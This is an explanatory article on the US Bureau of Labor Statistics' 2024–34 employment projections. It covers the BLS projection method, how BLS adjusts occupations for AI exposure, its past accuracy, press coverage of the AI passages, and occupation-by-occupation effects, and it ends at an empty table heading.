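# The US Bureau of Labor Statistics 2024–34 Employment Projections and What They Said About AI

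## How BLS projects employment and where AI enters

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US government's main agency for labor data, publishes ten-year employment projections by industry and occupation each year. Each edition, or projection cycle, is named after its base and target years. In the 2024–34 cycle, published on 28 August 2025, BLS projected that total employment would rise 3.1 percent, from 170.0 million jobs to 175.2 million. BLS also updated the Occupational Outlook Handbook (OOH), its public career guide. The guide's profiles describe what people in an occupation do and earn, and how and why BLS expects the number of jobs to change.

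Students, parents, jobseekers and career counselors use the projections to see which occupations are in demand, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2025), the news release for the 2024–34 cycle. State workforce agencies base their own projections on the national ones, and policymakers use both when deciding which education and training to fund.

In a technical note at the end of the release, BLS says it intends the projections as a potential scenario, not a forecast. They describe what BLS would expect if certain assumptions held. Two of those assumptions largely determine how artificial intelligence (AI) can appear in the numbers. BLS assumes that the economy will be at full employment in 2034 and that technology will keep changing work at about its historical pace.

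### From population to occupations

BLS has used the same basic method since the late 1970s. It explains the method in the *Employment Projections* chapter of its Handbook of Methods, a technical manual separate from the career guide. Staff start with the whole population and work down to individual occupations, repeating the steps until the results agree with one another.

BLS begins with the Census Bureau's population projections. For each group by age, sex, race and ethnicity, it smooths past participation rates (the share of people working or looking for work) and extends the trend. It then multiplies the projected rates by the projected population to get the labor force, which is the main limit on growth in the rest of the projections.

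BLS then enters its labor force projection into a commercial model of the whole economy, along with values it sets itself, including the growth of labor productivity (output per hour of work), inflation and energy prices. The model produces gross domestic product (GDP) and its main parts, such as consumer spending and investment. BLS could raise the productivity figure here if it believed that AI would make the whole economy more productive, but it chooses to keep that figure in line with history.

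Next come the industries. Staff divide the projected spending among detailed goods and services, and an input-output model works out how much each industry must produce, including what industries sell to each other. Let *e* be final demand for each commodity, *B* the commodities each industry uses per dollar of its output, and *D* the share of each commodity that each industry makes. Total commodity output *q* has to cover industries' own needs as well as final demand, so *q* = *Bg* + *e*, where *g* is industry output. Since *g* = *Dq*, the solution is

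*g* = *D*(*I* − *BD*)⁻¹*e*

with *I* the identity matrix. The practical upshot is that demand spreads. More spending on data centers would raise output in the industries that supply them as well as in the industry that runs them, so AI can add jobs in the projections without anyone making a judgment about automation.

To project employment from output, BLS estimates an equation for each industry that relates hours of work to output, wages relative to prices, and a time trend representing technological change. Analysts then compare the implied productivity growth with the industry's past growth. If they expect technology to make an industry depart from its past, they can adjust the result by hand.

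The last step divides each industry's jobs among occupations in the National Employment Matrix, a table that covered 832 occupations and 292 industries in the 2024–34 cycle. An industry's staffing pattern is the share of its jobs in each occupation. BLS economists read articles, study past data and interview experts to decide whether an occupation's share should rise or fall. BLS calls a recorded reason for such a change a utilization factor. AI might let one worker do more, let software take over a task, or let people in another occupation do the task with software's help. BLS has a category for each of these effects, and others for changes in what an industry produces and in who employs the workers.

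Suppose an industry starts with 1,000,000 jobs, 4 percent of them in one occupation, and grows by 8 percent over the decade.

| | Base year | Target year, share unchanged | Target year, AI cuts the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the industry | 1,000,000 | 1,080,000 | 1,080,000 |
| Occupation's share | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Jobs in the occupation | 40,000 | 43,200 | 38,880 |
| Change over the decade | | +8.0% | −2.8% |

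The share falls by a tenth, which slightly outweighs the industry's 8 percent growth, so the occupation shrinks by 2.8 percent (1.08 × 0.9 = 0.972). If the share had fallen only to 3.8 percent, the occupation would have grown, and readers of the OOH would have seen the increase but not the AI-related reduction in it. BLS calculates the national figure by adding up the occupation's jobs in every industry that employs it, including self-employed workers.

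Shares within an industry must sum to 100 percent, so the 4,320 jobs that the occupation loses in the last column go to other occupations in the same industry. Cutting a staffing-pattern share therefore moves jobs between occupations in the matrix without reducing the industry's total, which stays at 1,080,000.

### What full employment rules out

The full-employment assumption works the same way for the economy as a whole. BLS defines full employment as GDP at its potential and the unemployment rate at the level that does not push inflation up. Some people are between jobs, but none are unemployed because of weak demand. BLS sensibly makes this assumption because people planning a career or a training program need to know about long-run shifts, and a guess about whether 2034 will fall in a recession would obscure them.

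The projected employment total shows almost nothing about AI's effect on unemployment. BLS calculates it by taking the projected labor force, subtracting people who are between jobs, and adjusting for people who hold more than one job. If AI eliminated two million office jobs by 2034 and the people who had held them found no other work, the method could not capture that outcome. It links the supply of labor to the demand for it, so it would count those two million people in other jobs. Nor would it count them as having given up looking for work, because BLS extends participation rates from past trends.

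The projected 3.1 percent growth is therefore not evidence that AI will leave few people unemployed. BLS attributes the slowdown from 13.0 percent growth in 2014–24 largely to an aging population and slower labor force growth, so the slowdown is not a measure of jobs lost to AI.

### The productivity argument

In the technical note BLS takes up the possibility that AI will speed up technological progress, and argues that this need not change the employment projections at all. The argument rests on an identity:

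jobs = output ÷ output per job

If output per job and total output both rise by 10 percent, the number of jobs stays the same. BLS reasons that if full employment is maintained, faster productivity growth would mean faster GDP growth. A productivity gain that was uniform across industries would therefore raise output without changing employment.

If AI raises productivity more in some industries than in others, it can shift jobs between them, and the direction depends on demand. Take two invented industries that each have 100 jobs and make 100 units of output. AI raises output per job by 20 percent in the first and has no effect on the second. If customers want 10 percent more of the first industry's output, it needs 110 ÷ 1.2, or about 92 jobs, and under full employment the other eight workers move to the second industry. If lower prices lead customers to want 30 percent more, the first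 industry needs about 108 jobs and draws workers in. To project these shifts, BLS would need to know how much AI will raise productivity in each industry and how buyers will respond. BLS writes that its methods could handle uneven gains, but that it has "no data on which to base these differential productivity impacts". It prefers a scenario grounded in history to adjustments that it calls "highly speculative".

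The identity is beyond dispute, but output rises in step with productivity because BLS has assumed full employment, so the argument doesn't show that displaced workers would find jobs. The case of uniform productivity growth is probably a simplification even on BLS's own terms, since its model of consumer spending depends on income, and people don't spend extra income in the same proportions as before. Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, points out in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (2020) that richer households buy more services relative to goods. A perfectly even productivity gain could therefore still shift jobs between industries by making households richer.

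### How BLS chooses occupations to study

The technical note's argument concerns industries. BLS addresses AI's effects on particular occupations mostly through the staffing patterns, which its economists do adjust. They cannot research 832 occupations in equal depth, so they start from published scores of AI exposure, meaning how far AI could do or assist an occupation's tasks. The BLS poster *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment* describes using scores that Felten and colleagues published in 2021, then updating them with scores from Eloundou and colleagues (2024).

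A high score only prompts staff to look more closely at an occupation. They study its tasks and consider whether generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images, sound or video) would make workers more productive, replace some of them, or add to the demand for what they do. According to BLS slides on the process, staff use interviews, articles and research papers to write a report, then use the report to make numerical adjustments. Insurance claims adjusters and software developers are both exposed to AI, but staff expected it to reduce the need for adjusters, while they thought demand for software would keep employers hiring developers even as AI wrote more of the code.

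BLS makes an adjustment only when there is convincing evidence of a change, and even then conservatively. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) explains the reasoning of the economists who make the projections. Past data already reflect the effects of an established technology. For a new one, the economists have to assume how useful it will be, what it will cost, how it will be regulated and how fast employers will adopt it. The paper judges the timing and scale of many effects of generative AI too uncertain to include. If an occupation has no AI adjustment, BLS may therefore expect no effect, or it may expect one it can't quantify, and the projected number doesn't show which.

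### Does technology change jobs at its historical pace?

BLS is this cautious because it assumes that new technology takes a long time to change employment. It lists this among the general assumptions of its method, and in the technical note it refers readers to a July 2022 article by Michael J. Handel in the *Monthly Labor Review*, BLS's own journal.

Handel collected 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had cited as threatened by robots and AI, such as truck drivers, financial advisors, cashiers and paralegals. He compared their growth in 1999–2009 and 2008–18 with BLS projections for 2008–18 and 2019–29. If AI had begun to destroy jobs faster than earlier computing did, the effect should have appeared in these occupations. As a group they grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than all jobs (6.6 percent) and close to the 7.8 percent that BLS had projected.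 The occupations that earlier computing had affected little grew by 13.9 percent.

Handel also measured how often occupations collapse. Between 1999 and 2018, only about 15 percent of occupations, with 9 percent of the jobs, shrank by a quarter or more per decade. The steepest losses were in work such as data entry and word processing, and were caused by computer technology that was decades old. Handel compared this record with a widely cited estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk of automation, and found no losses on that scale. The comparison is rather weak, since a job can be at risk without having been lost, but his finding that large occupations rarely collapse doesn't depend on it.

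The group total makes the BLS projections look more accurate than they were, though, because errors in opposite directions cancel. BLS had projected that the number of computer programmers would fall by 2.9 percent in 2008–18, and it fell by 41.3 percent. It projected an 11.1 percent decline for telemarketers, whose number fell by 50.9 percent. The number of customer service representatives grew by 32.0 percent, compared with a projected 17.7 percent. BLS researchers mostly attributed the loss of programming jobs to offshoring, and the loss of telemarketing jobs to do-not-call lists and caller ID, so these two cases are poor evidence about AI, though they are decent evidence that a gradual projection can miss a fast decline.

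The bigger limitation is that Handel's employment figures stop before 2020, and his article came out four months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. His figures for 2019–29 are BLS projections that assumed gradual change, so they can't test that assumption. The study does establish that an earlier wave of alarm about AI, in the 2010s, went well beyond what actually happened.

Machovec and her colleagues offer two precedents. One of them dates from the early 2000s, when digital cameras were about to displace film. BLS lowered its projection for photographic process workers before any decline had appeared in its data, and projected that their employment would fall 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014. It fell about 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800. Machovec and her colleagues present this as a case where research let BLS see a change coming. BLS did get the direction right, but the decline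 it projected was only about a third of the actual one, even though the technology was mature, its path was clear, and the evidence was about as good as this kind of evidence gets.

Truck drivers are the better example of why to be cautious about predicted job losses. In the 2010s, many people expected self-driving vehicles to replace them. BLS judged that regulation and safety concerns would slow adoption and made no adjustment to its projections. Employment of heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. However, BLS economists chose both this example and the digital camera to explain their approach, and generative AI partly resembles each. It is new and uncertain, as autonomous driving was, but like the digital camera, it can reach users without regulatory approval.

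### The record and the critics

BLS also evaluates its past projections. Its latest *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, from April 2026, covers 2014–24. Earlier evaluations cover 2012–22 and 2008–18.

| Projection cycle | Projected job growth | Actual job growth | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 10.1% | 6.7% | 78% of occupations |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 77% of occupational groups |
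| 2014–24 | 6.5% | 12.9% | 86% of occupational groups |

For 2014–24, actual employment growth was almost double the projection. BLS attributes such errors mainly to recessions, recoveries and the size of the labor force, so they provide little information about technology. Errors in occupations' projected shares of total employment are more informative. BLS compares its projected shares with a naive model in which every occupation keeps its starting share. For detailed occupations in 2014–24, the errors summed to 19.6 percentage points for BLS and 21.1 for the naive model. The BLS error was therefore about 7 percent smaller, compared with about 4 percent smaller in 2012–22.

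The office and administrative support group is especially relevant because BLS expects AI to reduce employment there. The group's share of jobs changed by 2.07 percentage points in 2014–24. BLS projected less than a third of that change, missing by 1.44 points.

The strongest published criticism comes from Atalay's comparison of BLS projections with Frey and Osborne's automation index, which gives each occupation a single number. BLS's projections from 2010 explained 25.6 percent of the variation in how occupations' shares of the workforce grew up to 2019, and the index alone explained 18.5 percent. Atalay then removed from both the index and actual growth whatever the BLS projections could account for, and compared what was left. The index explained a further 8.3 percent of the variation. Published information about automation risk therefore contained something that BLS had not used, which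 counts against BLS's practice of waiting for convincing evidence. The result also supports a more favorable view of Frey and Osborne than Handel's, because their index was useful for ranking occupations whether or not their 47 percent estimate was right.

It is less clear how much this should worry BLS. Atalay measured the relationship after the fact, and nobody in 2010 could have known how heavily to weight the index. The index also has a 0.79 correlation with how routine an occupation's tasks are, so ordinary computerization may account for much of the gain. Generative AI affects writing, design and programming, where routineness may be a poor predictor. Atalay concluded that the BLS projections perform well but have room for improvement.

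In an August 2026 factsheet, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, BLS defends its assumption that technology will progress at its historical pace. It writes that the assumption "has generally proven strong", partly because employers and workers need time to fit new technology into their business. It adds that AI may push progress above the past rate, and that it issues new projections every year to take in new evidence. Annual revision is a safeguard for a state agency that updates its plans each year, but it is less help to a student who chose a four-year degree based on an older edition.

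Like its critics, BLS acknowledges that if technology advanced much more rapidly than it has historically, past relationships would probably break down and its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results", as it puts it in the technical note. BLS kept that wording a year later in *Employment Projections* (2026), the release for 2025–35, which also introduced categories of AI exposure.

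It is hard to tell from the evidence so far whether that has begun to happen. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) reported that employment in 18 occupations BLS had flagged as exposed fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent, a gap of one percentage point. But BLS already projects that office and administrative support, which includes several of these occupations, will shrink by 3.9 percent over the decade while total employment grows by 3.1 percent, a gap of about 0.7 points a year. One year with a slightly larger gap is limited evidence.

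Faster progress in AI models would not settle the question either, because the assumption is about how quickly employers change whom they hire. A jump in national productivity would not settle it, because the gains behind it could be even or uneven. Convincing evidence would be several years of staffing patterns in which exposed occupations lost share much faster than they used to. By then, the historical data would include the decline, and BLS would be extrapolating from it.

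## What the August 2025 release said about AI and how the press reported it

Most of what BLS announced on 28 August 2025 had little to do with AI. It projected that total employment would grow by 3.1 percent, or 5.2 million jobs, by 2034. Healthcare and social assistance would add about 2.0 million jobs, by far the most of any sector. BLS attributed this mainly to an aging population and chronic conditions such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes.

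The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) mentioned AI in four passages of the release, outside the technical note. It expected AI to support employment in technology and professional services, electricity generation, and computer occupations, and to reduce employment in office and sales work. In each passage, BLS gave AI as one of several causes, and it did not estimate how many jobs AI would add or remove.

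### Where BLS expected AI to add jobs

BLS projected that professional, scientific and technical services would add 812,500 jobs, an increase of 7.5 percent, and that the information sector would add 192,300, an increase of 6.5 percent. Together they account for about a million jobs, a fifth of the projected increase in wage and salary employment. BLS expected demand for AI-based systems to drive hiring in both sectors, along with demand for data processing, software development, research services and related consulting.

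AI systems are one of the five items on that list, and the sectors are broad. Professional services include law firms, accountants and veterinary practices, and the information sector includes film studios and phone companies. The million jobs are the net gain BLS expected in these sectors from all causes combined. *Solar electric power generation employment projected to grow 180.2 percent* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) gives a similar list, attributing the rapid growth of several industries to demand for software, cybersecurity, cloud computing and AI systems.

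The passage on electricity describes the fastest growth but the fewest new jobs. BLS expected demand for electricity to rise, primarily because of AI, electric vehicles and new data centers. It said this was why the four fastest-growing industries in the economy all generate power: solar, wind, geothermal, and a small remainder that includes tidal power. Together they would add 41,600 jobs, less than one percent of the national increase. Services for the elderly and people with disabilities would add 528,500, almost 13 times as many.

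Rising demand for electricity can't be the whole explanation even for those 41,600 jobs. The four industries belong to the utilities sector, which BLS expected to add only 28,700 jobs. The rest of the sector, including fossil-fuel and nuclear plants and gas and water suppliers, would therefore lose about 12,900 jobs on balance. AI may be a reason the country needs more power, but whether solar and wind farms do the hiring depends on how the country chooses to generate electricity.

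AI had a more direct role in the projections for computer and mathematical occupations. BLS projected that this group would grow by 10.1 percent, or 545,600 jobs, making it the second-fastest-growing occupational group after healthcare support. It expected the growth to come "in part" from continued development of AI and in part from the increasing amount of data available to analyze. BLS linked data scientists to building AI models and integrating applications into businesses, but it attributed growth in information security analysts, who are in the same group, to more frequent and more severe cyberattacks.

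### Where BLS expected AI to reduce jobs

Office and administrative support is the largest occupational group in the country, with 19.3 million jobs in 2024. BLS projected a decline of 3.9 percent, or 761,900 jobs, and wrote that automated systems, "including AI", would contribute to it. This wording does not specify how much of the decline would come from AI. Automated systems also include scheduling software and online forms, which were replacing clerical work long before generative AI.

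BLS projected that employment in sales occupations would fall by 2.0 percent, or 297,800 jobs. It expected e-commerce growth and the use of AI for routine calls, chats and sales analysis to limit demand for sales workers. It didn't estimate how much of the decline each would cause.

In the release, BLS attributed some projected job losses to technologies it did not describe as AI, though some of them may well use it. It attributed a 1.1 percent decline in employment in production occupations to advances in automation, and job losses in mining partly to robotics and drones. It projected that retail trade would lose 181,900 jobs, more than any other sector, because of automation, consolidation and e-commerce.

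### Why the figures don't add up to an AI effect

The sector and occupation figures can't be added together to find AI's net effect on employment, because they count the same jobs in two ways. A programmer at a software company, for example, is in both the information sector and the computer group. Occupational groups don't overlap, so the projected changes in the three that BLS connected to AI can be added, but the total, a loss of 514,100 jobs, isn't AI's net effect either.

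The published employment changes reflect both the growth of the whole economy and changes in what employers need. A rough way to separate the two is to calculate how many jobs each occupational group would have in 2034 if it kept its 2024 share of total employment, using data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by major occupational group*.

| Occupational group | Jobs in 2024 | Projected change | 2034 jobs compared with an unchanged share |
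|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 5,416,700 | +545,600 | +379,500 |
| Office and administrative support | 19,325,200 | −761,900 | −1,354,500 |
| Sales and related | 14,532,600 | −297,800 | −743,400 |

If office workers' share of employment stayed the same, their number would grow with the economy to about 19.9 million. BLS projected 18.6 million, so the shortfall is nearly twice the published decline. For sales workers, the shortfall is two and a half times the published decline. But the last column doesn't measure AI's effect either, because it includes the effects of older software, e-commerce, and differences in growth between industries. An economy with more home care and fewer shops needs fewer salespeople regardless of technology.

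BLS published only one set of projections, which includes its AI-related adjustments. Isolating the effect of AI would require a second set without those adjustments. Anyone who cites BLS for the number of jobs that AI will create or destroy is therefore adding something BLS didn't provide.

### Lists of fast-growing jobs

Most press stories listed growing occupations for people choosing a career and mentioned AI in only a sentence or two. BLS encouraged such stories a week after the release by publishing *Employment of wind turbine service technicians expected to increase 49.9 percent* (2025). Wind turbine technicians and solar panel installers topped most lists, although the two occupations combined were projected to add fewer than 20,000 jobs.

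jgalvan's (2025) post for the Association for Career and Technical Education listed fast-growing occupations that suit vocational students and didn't mention AI. It gave growth in healthcare and social assistance as 8.7 percent, but the BLS figure was 8.4 percent. Stacker's *50 fastest-growing jobs for the future* (2025) mentioned AI at the start, but drew on a World Economic Forum report about the skills employees will need.

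Quartz included more about AI with its list, opening with AI "triggering mass layoffs" and offering the BLS projections as a way to future-proof a career. It accurately quoted BLS on demand for AI systems in professional services and information, but left out the passage on office and sales workers, the part of the release most relevant to the layoffs in its opening. It also called its ten occupations "industries", although BLS projects occupations and industries separately. In the release, BLS explicitly connected only one of the ten, data scientists, to AI.

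Other outlets led with healthcare. NewsNation's *These are the 10 fastest-growing jobs over the next decade* listed the same ten occupations as Quartz, but opened with the almost 2 million jobs that BLS expected healthcare and social assistance to add. It described AI as part of the reason for growth in professional services, as the release did, but didn't mention any AI-related declines. Business Insider's story from the week of the release, excerpted in Briefly's *The 15 jobs projected to have the best growth over a decade*, ranked occupations by the number of jobs they would add. Home health and personal care aides came first, with about 740,000 more jobs, more than BLS projected for all computer and mathematical occupations combined. Business Insider also quoted Cory Stahle, an economist at the research arm of the job site Indeed, who linked the expected growth in software developers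 to "increasing enthusiasm around AI technologies".

Ranking occupations by number of jobs added is more useful than ranking them by percentage growth, at least for someone who wants to know where the work will be. A 50 percent increase in a tiny occupation can mean only 6,800 new jobs. The choice of ranking also affects how important AI seems, because percentages favor small technical occupations and job counts favor care work, which BLS expects to grow mainly because the population is aging.

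### Explanations for slow growth

Reporters who led with the slowdown in job growth, from 13.0 percent in the previous decade to a projected 3.1 percent, could most easily have mistaken a demographic change for an AI effect. The two more careful analyses did not make this mistake.

In *Fewer Immigrants Means Fewer Workers, Less Growth*, the economist Dean Baker attributed the slowdown to immigration policy and retirement. By his count, immigrants accounted for 6.6 million of the 19.2 million jobs added between 2014 and 2024, but the government was now restricting immigration and deporting people already in the country. The youngest baby boomers will turn 70 by 2034. Baker doubted that more women would enter the workforce to make up the difference, because participation among women aged 25 to 54 had been nearly flat for 25 years.

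Baker is surely right that the slowdown is mostly about the supply of workers, but his title overstates the role of immigration. The projected gain is 14.0 million jobs smaller than the one he gives for the previous decade. Even if immigrants added no jobs by 2034, that would explain 6.6 million of the difference, or less than half. Another part of the difference is unrelated to population. The economy was still recovering from a deep recession in 2014, so some of the growth that followed came from unemployed people going back to work.

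Baker treats AI only as a possible boost to productivity. GDP growth is roughly employment growth plus productivity growth. The BLS projections imply employment growth of 0.3 percent a year, and the Congressional Budget Office projected productivity growth of 1.6 percent, which gives GDP growth of about 1.9 percent. Productivity had grown by only 0.3 percent in the first half of 2025, and at that rate GDP would grow by 0.6 percent a year. If the optimists about AI were right, GDP growth could be well above 1.9 percent. Baker holds employment growth at 0.3 percent in all these cases, so AI changes how much the country produces but not the number of jobs, as in the productivity argument in BLS's technical note.

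Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) also gave a demographic explanation. It calculated from the BLS projections that the country would have about 4.3 million fewer workers in 2034 than if participation rates held steady. Because BLS derives employment from the labor force, steady participation would have raised projected job growth from 3.1 percent to between 5 and 6 percent. Hiring Lab overstated its case when it wrote that the labor force was "quietly shrinking", since BLS could not have projected 5.2 million more jobs without a larger labor force. But it correctly attributed the slow growth to aging rather than a weak economy.

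*U.S. Job Market Outlook*, from the job board WhatJobs, was less careful. It discussed the slow growth alongside automation and AI "reshaping which jobs survive", and mentioned the baby boomers only as future patients. It didn't claim that AI had caused the slowdown, but it gave no other explanation, so readers could easily conclude that. It also called the projections a forecast, and attributed losses in factory work to robots and "AI-driven machinery", although BLS had mentioned only automation. An unnamed analyst told the site that the estimates were conservative and that AI could hit routine jobs harder. That is a reasonable point, given how cautiously BLS adjusts for AI, but WhatJobs didn't explain BLS's method.

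### Stories about AI

A few stories made AI central. Market Realist's *These Are the Jobs Projected to Be in High Demand* (2026) treated AI mainly as a source of work. It covered energy and technology first, where AI would raise demand, and then healthcare, although healthcare would add far more jobs. It ended by claiming that roles "working alongside AI" would grow and roles that rely solely on AI would not, a distinction BLS did not make in the release.

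FinanceBuzz presented AI as a threat. It listed ten occupations that the BLS projected would shrink and attributed most of the declines to AI, often citing other studies. For order clerks, AI-based order systems were the only reason it gave for a projected 17.2 percent decline. Word processors and typists had the steepest projected decline on its list, 36.1 percent, which it attributed to AI writing tools and voice recognition. But Handel's study of past employment found that ordinary computers were already eliminating this kind of work in the 2000s, so AI can hardly be responsible for the whole trend.

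FinanceBuzz's figures also show why AI exposure is a poor guide to job loss. It cited an estimate that AI could do 94 percent of the tasks of payroll and timekeeping clerks, next to a BLS projection that their employment would fall by 16.7 percent. Both could be correct, since employers may be slow to adopt the software or may keep clerks to check its work and handle exceptions. The BLS projection could also underestimate the decline. FinanceBuzz used the first number as if it explained the second, although they measure different things.

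Quartz, NewsNation, Market Realist, FinanceBuzz and WhatJobs all left out BLS's assumptions that the economy would be at full employment in 2034 and that technology would progress at its historical pace. The omission matters most in the stories about AI, because readers worried about losing an office job would want to know that the projected 3.9 percent decline assumes no unusually fast technological change.

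The most careful account for a general audience came from a state agency. In April 2026, Cunningham explained in *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon* (2026) that BLS had first asked whether enough was known about AI to judge the direction and size of its effects. Oregon then used the BLS findings in its own 2024–34 projections. In July, almost eleven months after the projections came out, BLS published its own article, *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), which described AI as raising demand for some occupations and dampening it for others.

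## How AI was used to explain the outlook for particular occupations

BLS explained its outlook for individual occupations in three places. The profiles in the *Occupational Outlook Handbook* give short reasons. A table of utilization factors, which BLS published with the projections on 28 August 2025, has a sentence or two on each factor. The longest discussion of AI is in *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34*, which Michael Rieley and Javier Colato of BLS wrote for the *Monthly Labor Review* in January 2026. They warned readers not to take their examples of AI's effects as "exhaustive or definitive".

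The table below shows whether BLS expected AI to raise or lower demand for workers in twelve occupations, and how it projected employment in each would change after considering all factors.

| Occupation | AI's effect on demand | Jobs in 2024 | Projected change in jobs | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | Lowers | 2,814,000 | −153,700 | −5.5 |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | Lowers | 356,100 | −18,200 | −5.1 |
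| Medical transcriptionists | Lowers | 43,900 | −2,200 | −4.9 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | Lowers | 376,200 | +600 | +0.2 |
| Technical writers | Lowers | 56,400 | +500 | +0.9 |
| Interpreters and translators | Lowers | 75,300 | +1,300 | +1.7 |
| Graphic designers | Lowers | 265,900 | +5,700 | +2.1 |
| Medical records specialists | Lowers | 194,800 | +13,800 | +7.1 |
| Personal financial advisors | Lowers | 326,000 | +31,200 | +9.6 |
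| Training and development specialists | Raises | 452,300 | +48,700 | +10.8 |
| Software developers | Raises | 1,693,800 | +267,700 | +15.8 |
| Data scientists | Raises | 245,900 | +82,500 | +33.5 |
| All occupations | | 169,956,100 | +5,211,800 | +3.1 |

BLS expected AI to lower demand for nine of the twelve, but it projected that only three would shrink.

### Occupations that BLS expected to shrink

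Customer service representatives have by far the largest projected job loss in the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) July 2026 list of AI- and IT-related occupations. Automated phone systems and virtual assistants were already doing some of their work, and Rieley and Colato expected AI to take over more of it. BLS recorded demand pushing the other way only in hospitals run by local governments, which have a reason to hire more representatives because federal payment rules reward patient satisfaction.

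AI changes how claims adjusters estimate damage, because it can assess photographs of damaged property and help work out a payment. BLS cited no demand for adjusters that would offset this effect. Medical transcriptionists turn doctors' recorded speech into text, which AI can now do directly. Growing demand for healthcare increases the need for transcription, but BLS didn't expect this to offset the effect of AI.

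These declines are mild. A loss of 5.5 percent over ten years is less than 0.6 percent a year, and about 19 of every 20 transcription jobs would still exist in 2034. That is a surprisingly small loss for an occupation whose central task software can do. Transcriptionists may keep some work correcting the software's output, but the assumption that technology changes employment at its historical pace probably explains at least as much of the result.

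### Occupations with little or slow growth

BLS expected AI to speed up much of the work of paralegals, technical writers, translators and graphic designers without reducing their numbers. AI tools help paralegals review contracts, do legal research and sort through documents exchanged in lawsuits. Technical writers can produce documentation faster, and better machine translation lets each translator do more. Graphic designers can use generative AI to try out ideas and make first drafts, leaving more time for the later stages of a design.

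Rieley and Colato don't name a particular source of new demand for any of the four occupations. Presumably employment in them holds up because the industries that employ them are growing. The implied effect of AI is small. If graphic designers kept their 2024 share of all jobs, there would be about 274,100 in 2034, but BLS projected 271,500, about 1 percent fewer. For paralegals the difference is about 3 percent. These differences include every other influence on the two occupations as well as AI.

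Some of these explanations are also hard to trace to a change in the numbers. BLS recorded AI as a reason for cutting the share of jobs held by paralegals and technical writers, but its table of utilization factors has no entry for graphic designers or for interpreters and translators. BLS may have left their shares alone, or it may have extended a trend already in its data. Rieley and Colato connect the slow growth in jobs for special effects artists and animators (1.6 percent) to software that generates video, but the reason BLS recorded was that local television stations were merging and sharing staff.

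The evidence behind the explanations is uneven too. Rieley and Colato relied mostly on trade and news articles. Their source on paralegals dates from February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. For tutors they had much stronger evidence, a randomized trial published in June 2025 in which students learned more from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class. BLS projected that the number of tutors would rise by 0.6 percent. The explanations therefore describe AI as it was a year or more before they appeared, though this doesn't make the projections wrong.

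### Where other demand outweighs AI

Medical records specialists assign the codes that hospitals and insurers use for diagnoses and treatments. AI tools make this faster, but BLS expected coding to become more complex and the population aged 65 and over to grow from 59.7 million to 72.5 million by 2034. It projected that these specialists would hold a larger share of jobs, though AI would offset part of the increase.

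BLS also projected job growth in other healthcare occupations where AI can help with the work. AI helps radiologists read scans, and BLS projected that they would make up a smaller share of jobs in private hospitals and doctors' offices, but it still projected 2.7 percent more radiologists overall. It expected AI to help medical secretaries with billing and claims, but projected 35,300 more of them, an increase of 4.2 percent.

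Personal financial advisors also benefit from the aging population, because many baby boomers will want help planning for retirement. Automated services known as robo-advisors can already recommend investments, but Rieley and Colato expected them to have only a "mild effect" because they thought older clients with complicated finances were unlikely to trust them. This is one of the weaker arguments in the article, because it rests on a 2020 conference paper about older adults and robo-advisors, and people's willingness to take financial advice from software may well have changed since.

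Sales engineers, who sell complex technical products, are the clearest example of an occupation that BLS expected to grow even though AI would limit demand for it. BLS expected AI to take over some of their research, emails and proposals, so it lowered their share of jobs across all industries. It still projected that their number would grow by 5.5 percent, well above the average of 3.1 percent. This implies that the industries that employ sales engineers are projected to grow by more than 5.5 percent on average.

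The Bureau of Labor Statistics' July 2026 list ranked occupations by projected growth but didn't show whether AI was raising or lowering that growth. Sales engineers, medical records specialists and medical secretaries appear above the national average along with data scientists, so a reader could easily assume that AI was helping all of them.

### Occupations that AI helps to grow

Data scientists and software developers gain from the demand for AI systems and data analysis that BLS cited for computer occupations as a whole. Training and development specialists gain because employers will need someone to teach their staff to use each new AI tool.

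BLS expected AI to replace some of the data analysis that hydrologists do at consulting firms and to reduce demand for tutors. It recorded no similar effect for data scientists or training specialists, although AI that can do that work can presumably also analyze sales figures or teach office staff to use software. Demand for these two occupations may grow quickly enough to outweigh any such effect, as BLS expected for medical records specialists.

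The same issue arises on a much larger scale with programmers and software developers. Programmers mostly write and test code, while developers also decide what the software should do and how to design it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' OOH profile *Computer Programmers* gives 121,200 jobs in 2024 and a projected decline of 6 percent, or about 7,000 jobs. There are 14 times as many developers, and BLS projected an increase of 267,700.

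BLS gave two reasons for lowering programmers' projected share of jobs. Automation lets them finish some tasks faster, and at companies that design computer systems, people in other computer occupations increasingly do the programming. So part of the projected decline comes from work moving to people with other job titles, probably including developers.

BLS projected that developers would make up a rising share of jobs in all industries because more devices contain software and connect to the internet. It mentioned AI only for developers in scientific research and development, where it listed AI alongside robotics, electric vehicles and other technologies. AI is therefore only part of its explanation for the 267,700 jobs.

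Developers write code too, so automation should also let each of them produce more. Whether their number rises depends on how much more software customers want. If AI raised output per developer by 20 percent over the decade, software output would have to grow by about 39 percent (1.158 × 1.2 = 1.39) for the number of developers to grow by the projected 15.8 percent. If output per developer doubled, software output would have to grow by about 132 percent. BLS could be right about demand for software and still overestimate the number of developers if it underestimates how much each can produce.

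### How often BLS names AI

BLS doesn't publish a tally of the reasons in its table of utilization factors. By hand count, 49 entries in the August 2025 version include "AI" or "artificial intelligence". They cover 38 of the 832 occupations, some of which have separate entries for several industries.

| Direction | Entries that name AI | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
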